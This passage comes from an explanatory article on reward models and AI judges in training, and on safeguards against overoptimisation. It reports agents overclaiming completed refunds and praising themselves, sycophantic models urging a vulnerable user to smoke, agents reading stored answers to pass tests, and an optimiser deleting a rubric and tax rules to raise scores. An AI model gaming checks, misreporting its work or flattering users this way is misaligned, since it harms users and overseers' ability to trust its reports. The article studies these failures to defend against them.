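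A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers that people had compared was the best single predictor of these ratings. Its accuracy in ranking 20 well-known chatbots had almost no predictive value. A judge that ranks agents well may therefore be a poor source of training data, as the phone-agent study also suggested. Frick and colleagues raised the correlation further, to 0.80, by giving most weight to the categories of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that an agent can exploit a weakness in any one category. This is a reason to report a judge's worst false-pass rate alongside its average.

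Nine reward models is a small sample, and DPO on a fixed set of answers gives an agent fewer chances to find a judge's errors than reinforcement learning does. The votes are also biased, since Chatbot Arena users tend to prefer agreeable answers. The correlations with human preference data fell slightly when Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style.

Shang and colleagues explain that accuracy predicts unreliably because it counts every mistake as equally bad. They analyse a simplified form of reinforcement learning and sort a judge's errors by their effect on training.

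| Error | Effect | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for a bad output | Harmful, because the agent can learn to produce it | A failed refund that the agent reports as done |
| Middling score for a bad output that is common | Harmful, because the agent can get stuck on it | Half marks for looking up the order and stopping |
| Wrong score that is still below the agent's average | Usually benign, unless the output is among the best | A rude refusal that scores slightly too high |
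| Wrong score for a very unlikely output | Benign | A high score for a reply in Latin |
| Low score for a mediocre output | Beneficial if the agent would otherwise settle for it | No credit for refunding half the amount due |

An experiment that trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once demonstrated the danger of middling scores. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

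A wrong score on an unlikely output may still do harm if training lasts long enough. In the proof, the output's starting probability has to be below a threshold for the wrong score to be harmless, and that threshold falls exponentially with training time. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which self-praise took more than 400 steps to spread.

Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy measure so that a misranked pair no longer counts as an error if the judge scores the worse answer below the agent's current average, since training would be unlikely to favour that answer. They tested this on four language models, each trained with 13 different reward models. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In the main experiments another reward model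 served as the ground truth, so even these weak correlations may not hold for human judgement.

A judge can also be accurate yet give the agent too little to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared judges that marked each item in a rubric true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced better agents in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured its accuracy. Ratings probably produced better agents because they result in fewer ties, and under GRPO an agent learns nothing from a group of outputs that all get the same score.

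Other choices besides the use of ratings also mattered. Agents usually did best when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, and a small judge that had to mark a whole rubric at once became more lenient. Most of these differences were small, and the evidence that the agents improved comes from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues' agents learned to deceive. Ratings also give a biased judge more ways to rank an overclaim above an honest answer, so the extra learning they produce does not necessarily improve the agents.

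Testing the agent before training does not replace testing the judge. Eshuijs and colleagues compared scores on seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour their models later learned. Only a sycophancy test predicted that behaviour well, and only on a task where the model had to guess what the user wanted to hear. Early outputs were also poor predictors. On one task, three Qwen models showed no tendency to exploit vulnerable users at the start, but the smallest later became worse than models that had shown it from the beginning.

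An affordable best-of-N test is to draw up to 32 outputs for each task, let the judge pick the best of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and have people label the winners. If true quality falls as the number of outputs grows, the judge is unsafe to train on. Frick and colleagues ran this test with automatic checks in place of people, and note that picking from 32 outputs moves an agent about as far, in KL divergence, as PPO typically does. On a set of coding problems, many of their reward models chose worse answers as the number of options grew. A judge that passes may still be unsafe to train on, because Malik and colleagues found that good best-of-N results did not guarantee good results in PPO.

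### How reliable the human labels are

All these checks treat people's verdicts as the truth. But in AgentRewardBench, experts disagreed about roughly one run in ten, even though the web tasks had fairly clear goals. On questions of value, even the same person may judge the same case differently at different times.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating under one wording and zero under another. Across pairs of harm-related prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings differed by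 more than 30 points.

Only a stable opinion is a sound basis for reward, and Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several reasons why an answer may not reflect one. A person may have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot, depending on what the wording brings to mind, or misread the task. The remedy depends on the cause, and may be to discard the answer, rewrite the question or retrain the labeller.

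The raters' inconsistency matters more because it did not average out in the harmfulness dataset. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. The study does not show that the consistent raters were right, or that removing the others would produce a better reward model. Its comparison of equivalent wordings also uses only three pairs of prompts.

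A team can test its labellers' consistency with little extra work by giving them a few items twice, rewording some and changing the order of others. If a labeller contradicts their own earlier verdict on a tenth of episodes, the team should not expect a judge to match that labeller much better. Repetition will not reveal a labeller who consistently understands a word differently from the team, such as someone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting and can give the same answers every time.

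Labellers who make the same mistakes as the judge are a greater danger. If the refund team's reviewers read only the transcripts and believed exactly the overclaims that the judge scores as successes, their labels would match the judge's on every episode. The judge's specificity would appear to be 1, and the correction would leave the 64 per cent unchanged.

Training on people's approval can produce such errors, because it rewards whatever persuades them. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on users' ratings learned to manipulate and deceive the users who rewarded this behaviour, even when there were few of them. Eshuijs and colleagues built on this work with simulated users, half of whom were easy to exploit in this way. One was an aspiring fashion model who asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. A trained Llama model praised the idea and told the user to go for it, while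 a cautious new parent who asked about smoking got advice on other ways to handle stress. Across the two advice tasks, the simulated users gave lower ratings to answers that urged caution or recommended seeing a professional.

The researchers told a language model what each of these users wanted and had it play them, so the experiment shows what such ratings lead to, but not how many real people would give them. The withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that some real people do give such ratings.

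For refunds, a team can avoid this problem by checking the billing system. When there is no such record, reviewers can at least examine the work before reading the agent's summary of it. For advice, the most informative label may come weeks later, when the user knows whether the advice helped. That is too slow to reward every episode, but a team could still use a few hundred such labels to check its judge.

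## Safeguards when a proxy is used as a reward

A team with no better reward than a judge's score can use several safeguards to limit the damage, but each leaves some errors for the agent to exploit.

### Stopping early and returning to the experts

A team can train on the judge's score until overoptimisation begins, then collect new expert labels, update the judge and continue. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this loop on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. In each task, the same model served as both agent and judge. A stronger model stood in for the human expert and wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it. This was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans.

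Ye and Benton first trained agents directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 points for the plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

| How the judge improves | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
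| New rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

New rubrics helped with the stories but not with the plans, and rewriting the rubrics again after the first update added little. Fine-tuning the judge worked better than new rubrics, provided it learned from the expert's written critiques. After each update, training against a judge that had learned only to predict the expert's scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps. Critiques worked as well without scores as with them, so experts' time is better spent explaining what is wrong with an output than scoring it.

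The savings still leave a lot of work. For the stories, the fine-tuning run that needed the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 steps. If a person needed 15 minutes for each critique, the first 3,000 alone would take 750 hours.

Deciding when to stop training also requires labels, because the judge's own score keeps rising. In the runs with new rubrics, Ye and Benton had the expert score about 100 outputs every 50 steps and updated the judge if the expert's rating had dropped by more than one standard deviation. They found overoptimisation hard to reverse, as did Wolf and colleagues when they continued training from the previous round's weights.

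For the refund agent, 100 labels per check would be too few to detect the fall in its true success rate from 56 to 50 per cent over the first five rounds. The team would need about 550 labelled episodes at each check for a drop of that size to exceed twice its standard error.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and used the same model's score as both the training target and the measure of success. Even direct training on that score eventually made the outputs collapse into a few patterns, so they stopped the training manually. Recovering 100 per cent of the gain means matching the agent at the point where they stopped. With human experts, the loop would also preserve any mistake that the experts share with the judge.

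### Several judges

Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose the refund team adds more judges, each of which passes two-thirds of the failed overclaims, as the original does, and keeps only the episodes that every judge passes. If the judges err independently, two together pass 4/9 of the failed overclaims and three pass 8/27. With two judges, the odds of overclaiming grow by a factor of 1.11 per round instead of 1.33. With three, the odds fall slightly each round, to 0.96 times their previous value.

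Now suppose that half of the failed overclaims fool every judge because the transcript contains no sign that the payment failed. Each judge on its own still passes two-thirds of failed overclaims. But however many judges the team adds, at least 70 per cent of all overclaiming episodes pass, compared with 60 per cent of honest ones. The odds of overclaiming therefore grow by at least a sixth every round.

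Averaging the judges' scores would be even less effective. Each judge passes 80 per cent of overclaiming episodes, so their average score for these episodes is 0.8 whether the team uses two judges or twenty. Averaging reduces noise and cancels biases that point in opposite directions, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of judges in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions, with judges scoring each answer against a rubric. When a single judge supplied the reward, the choice of judge made a large difference. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on which of five judges was used.

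Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from each judge alone. Also excluding the roughly 5 per cent of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Each excluded answer's reward was replaced with its group's average, which gives the answer no weight in GRPO.

The paper's best method also gave more weight to the judge with the more certain rating. With a different pair of judges, this method scored 0.364. When it didn't exclude disputed answers, it scored 0.330, slightly worse than either judge alone.

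These gains may partly reflect chance. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench questions, the agent scored 0.314 with no answers excluded, 0.273 with 2 per cent excluded, 0.330 with 5 per cent and 0.301 with 9 per cent. This uneven pattern suggests that scores vary between training runs by about as much as the method improves them. The researchers also chose the threshold using questions that counted toward the final HealthBench score. For GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, they chose it using separate questions and trained each agent five times. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which was not a statistically significant difference.

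Excluding disputed answers doesn't remove errors the judges share, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment passed all three judges, so none of them would have counted as disputed. Exclusion can also discard cases where one judge correctly spotted a danger that the other missed.

A team could instead send disputed answers to human experts. But when Ye and Benton chose examples for new grading prompts based on the judge's uncertainty or its disagreement with the expert, the judge improved no more than it did with random examples.

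### Removing one known bias

A team whose judge overrates long answers can subtract a penalty for length from the reward, much as Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreement. The agent may then start to exploit some other bias instead, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call "reward bias substitution" in their paper of the same name.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on the scores of a public reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that relied on that test would have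 missed these problems.

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedges such as "I'm not certain" add words, and an answer without them sounds more confident. But accuracy changed much more than confidence did. Shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning, which would be a direct harm from the penalty rather than a new bias.

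#### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the problem

Teams usually test a corrected reward on an audit set, a fixed collection of outputs, for instance by checking that the reward no longer favours length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testers cannot reliably tell from any score computed on such a set whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere, even if they know the true quality of every output in the set.

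The proof compares four agents that differ only in how features go together in their own outputs. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the team removes length from it. If the features are normally distributed, the simple form of the covariance rule is exact, and training shifts the average of any feature by β times its covariance with the reward. Removing length therefore changes the result of training by

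change in a feature = −β × Cov(feature, length),

with the covariance taken over the starting agent's outputs. If an agent's longer answers tend to be more cautious, for example, removing the reward for length will make it more confident. The next table adapts the example in the proof, with β = 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
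|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit set are identical in all four cases, so every test on the audit set gives the same result. The outcomes differ because of covariances in the agent's outputs, which the audit set does not reflect.

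The proof holds only if the audit set comes from a source other than the starting agent. If the set consists of that agent's outputs, a team can reweight them with the exponential formula to estimate the effect of training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the agent far from its starting point, because a few high-scoring outputs then receive almost all the weight.

#### Published corrections and a better test

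Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without another taking its place. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, either in the published results or when the researchers retested the method. Twelve others reported that the trained agent had improved but did not track other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure whether true quality improved after training.

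One of the methods they retested adjusts a reward model's scores to remove their correlation with length. In answers pooled across prompts, the adjustment reduced the average strength of this correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. When answers were compared this way on one set of prompts, the adjustment had reversed the bias in four of the models, which now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before.

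A length penalty can also appear to work well. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained their agent on GPT-4o-mini's scores, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4 to 43 per cent. A length penalty reduced that share to 0.2 per cent, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The comparison does not cover confidence, so it cannot rule out the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found.

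As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose measuring several features in the trained agent's outputs. A team runs best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected reward and compares the results with those from the original reward. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with two starting models from different families. They prove that measuring true quality and the full list of irrelevant features on the trained agents is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

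Sycophancy is on the list because it can be linked to length. The paper's analysis covered 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour agreement. In the paper's training experiment, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

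In practice nobody has the full list of features. The test can show that a bias has not moved to any listed feature, but the agent may have found one that nobody measured. The test also compares averages, so it can miss a change that makes some answers much more confident and others less confident. Someone still has to judge whether the trained agent's answers are correct.

### Mechanical checks that outrank the judge

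A mechanical check tests a fixed condition, such as whether a file has the right format or a payment appears in a database. Persuasive wording cannot change the result, so a team can let the check overrule the judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi's 2026 field report, describes how an automated optimiser found errors that such checks could have blocked. In one case, the optimiser was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program could not read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as its best version, a problem that a person discovered.

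In another case, a data-processing error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

The system that Wahi built in response puts each proposed change through three stages:

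1. Fixed rules limit the number of edits and examples, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and check that the output format still works.
2. A language model reviews the change, for instance for signs that it has memorised test cases. It cannot approve anything that the fixed rules have rejected.
3. The system runs the agent again and undoes the change if the pass rate drops.

Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the system recorded 13 rejections and reversals. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Three other changes told the agent to read files or run commands, and two more added too many examples. The other two were the deleted rubric and a run that passed a deliberately impossible test case.

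The total makes the checks look somewhat more effective than they were. It includes the deleted rubric, which a person caught, and two rejections for too many examples, which happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the fixed rule did.

Restricting what the agent can access also mattered. In early runs, agents with access to files found stored answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. Without that access, the same set-up passed 68.1 per cent of them.

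Improving the judge was harder. Four successive changes to the code judge's instructions left its exact agreement with the reference scores between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent, no better than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9 per cent. That order may still be wrong for a reward, since Zhang and colleagues usually got better agents when the judge gave its verdict first.

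The field report is good evidence that these failures happen, but weak evidence of how much the checks help. It has a single author, describes an internal system that outsiders cannot inspect, and includes no comparison with a system without the checks. All the models came from one family, the test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate came from one run. For the code ratings, people scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest. On the largest suite, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 other cases, but none of the checks intervened in that run.

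Wahi's optimiser changed instructions rather than model weights, but the same order of authority can apply to a training reward. The refund team could give an episode no reward whenever the agent claims a completed refund that the billing system has no record of, regardless of the judge's verdict. This would remove the main advantage of overclaiming. For a research report, a program can check that the cited sources exist, but not that they support the argument. The agent can still exploit the judge on anything the rules don't cover.

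### Rewards and strategies that people can read

A reward model returns a score without an explanation. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for turning such a model into a written rubric. The method trains a language model to write rubrics and rewards it when a judge following the rubric makes the same choices between outputs as the reward model.

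They applied this method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model rewarded a confident tone, accepting the user's premise, and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubric for the expert model penalised false claims of completed actions, such as "email sent". Training the refund agent on the first model would therefore carry a higher risk of overclaiming, which a team could learn before training began.

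The rubric for ordinary users matched the reward model's choices on about 76 per cent of new pairs, so about a quarter of those choices remain unexplained and may contain other biases. Rubrics fitted directly to users' choices reached only about 64 per cent, probably because those choices are noisier. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion would produce a better agent. Like a length penalty, deleting a criterion is a way to remove a single bias, so it would need the same tests on the trained agent's outputs.

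People can also supply the criteria. In *CoVal*, another OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected rubrics from a crowd for contested prompts, and scores based on those rubrics predicted people's rankings in held-out data. However, that test used fixed answers, and training produces new ones. A rubric written before training cannot cover every behaviour that appears later, according to *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Criteria derived from pairs of preferred and rejected answers can inherit quirks of those preferences, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes. Choosing criteria by agreement among judges does not remove errors the judges share, and *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which uses this approach, leaves correlated biases to future work.

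A team can also look for exploits by reading instructions that an optimiser has written for the agent. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) does this with the optimiser GEPA on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the agent had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible faults in its answer. The judge read the whole response, including the list of faults, so the agent could score higher by not mentioning any.

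Instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack openly. Biddulph and Carroll examined the optimised instructions that made the agent hack most of the time on the word task. When they had asked the optimiser to look for exploits, a monitoring model found the hack stated in the instructions for 93 per cent of the hacked responses. For agents that had learned the hack through reinforcement learning, it found the hack stated in the chain of thought only 1 per cent of the time. The models used for these measurements agreed with two human annotators on 88 per cent of a sample of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93 per cent.

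A hack that appears in written instructions can be deleted. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the offending instructions, which reduced hacking, lowered the flawed reward and raised true quality, all without retraining. But they had told this model which hack to remove. A team facing an unknown bias would first have to recognise it in the text.

The method can also perform worse than reinforcement learning. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions matched the results of reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the agent. The study used a single agent model and only simple hacks that require no step-by-step reasoning.

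The refund team could run this inexpensive test before training. If the optimiser adds an instruction to announce every refund as complete, the judge is rewarding overclaims. Finding no such instruction would be less informative, because an agent that already overclaims may not need one, and the optimiser may miss the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll's optimiser found the word-task hack far less often when they did not ask it to look for exploits.

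### Labels needed and failures left

| Safeguard | Human labels it needs | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early and updating the judge | Hundreds to thousands of critiques of the agent's current outputs, plus regular checks for overoptimisation | Mistakes that the experts share with the judge |
| Several judges | None to run; a labelled sample to measure shared errors | Outputs that fool every judge |
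| Penalty for a known bias | Correctness labels for the trained agent's outputs, with and without the penalty | A shift to a bias that nobody measures |
| Mechanical checks | None per episode; some to test the rules | Anything the rules do not cover |
| Readable rubrics | Preference comparisons, or criteria that people write | Biases that the rubric omits or inherits |
| Optimising instructions first | None, but a person must read the result and recognise a hack | Hacks that the optimiser misses or the agent already uses |
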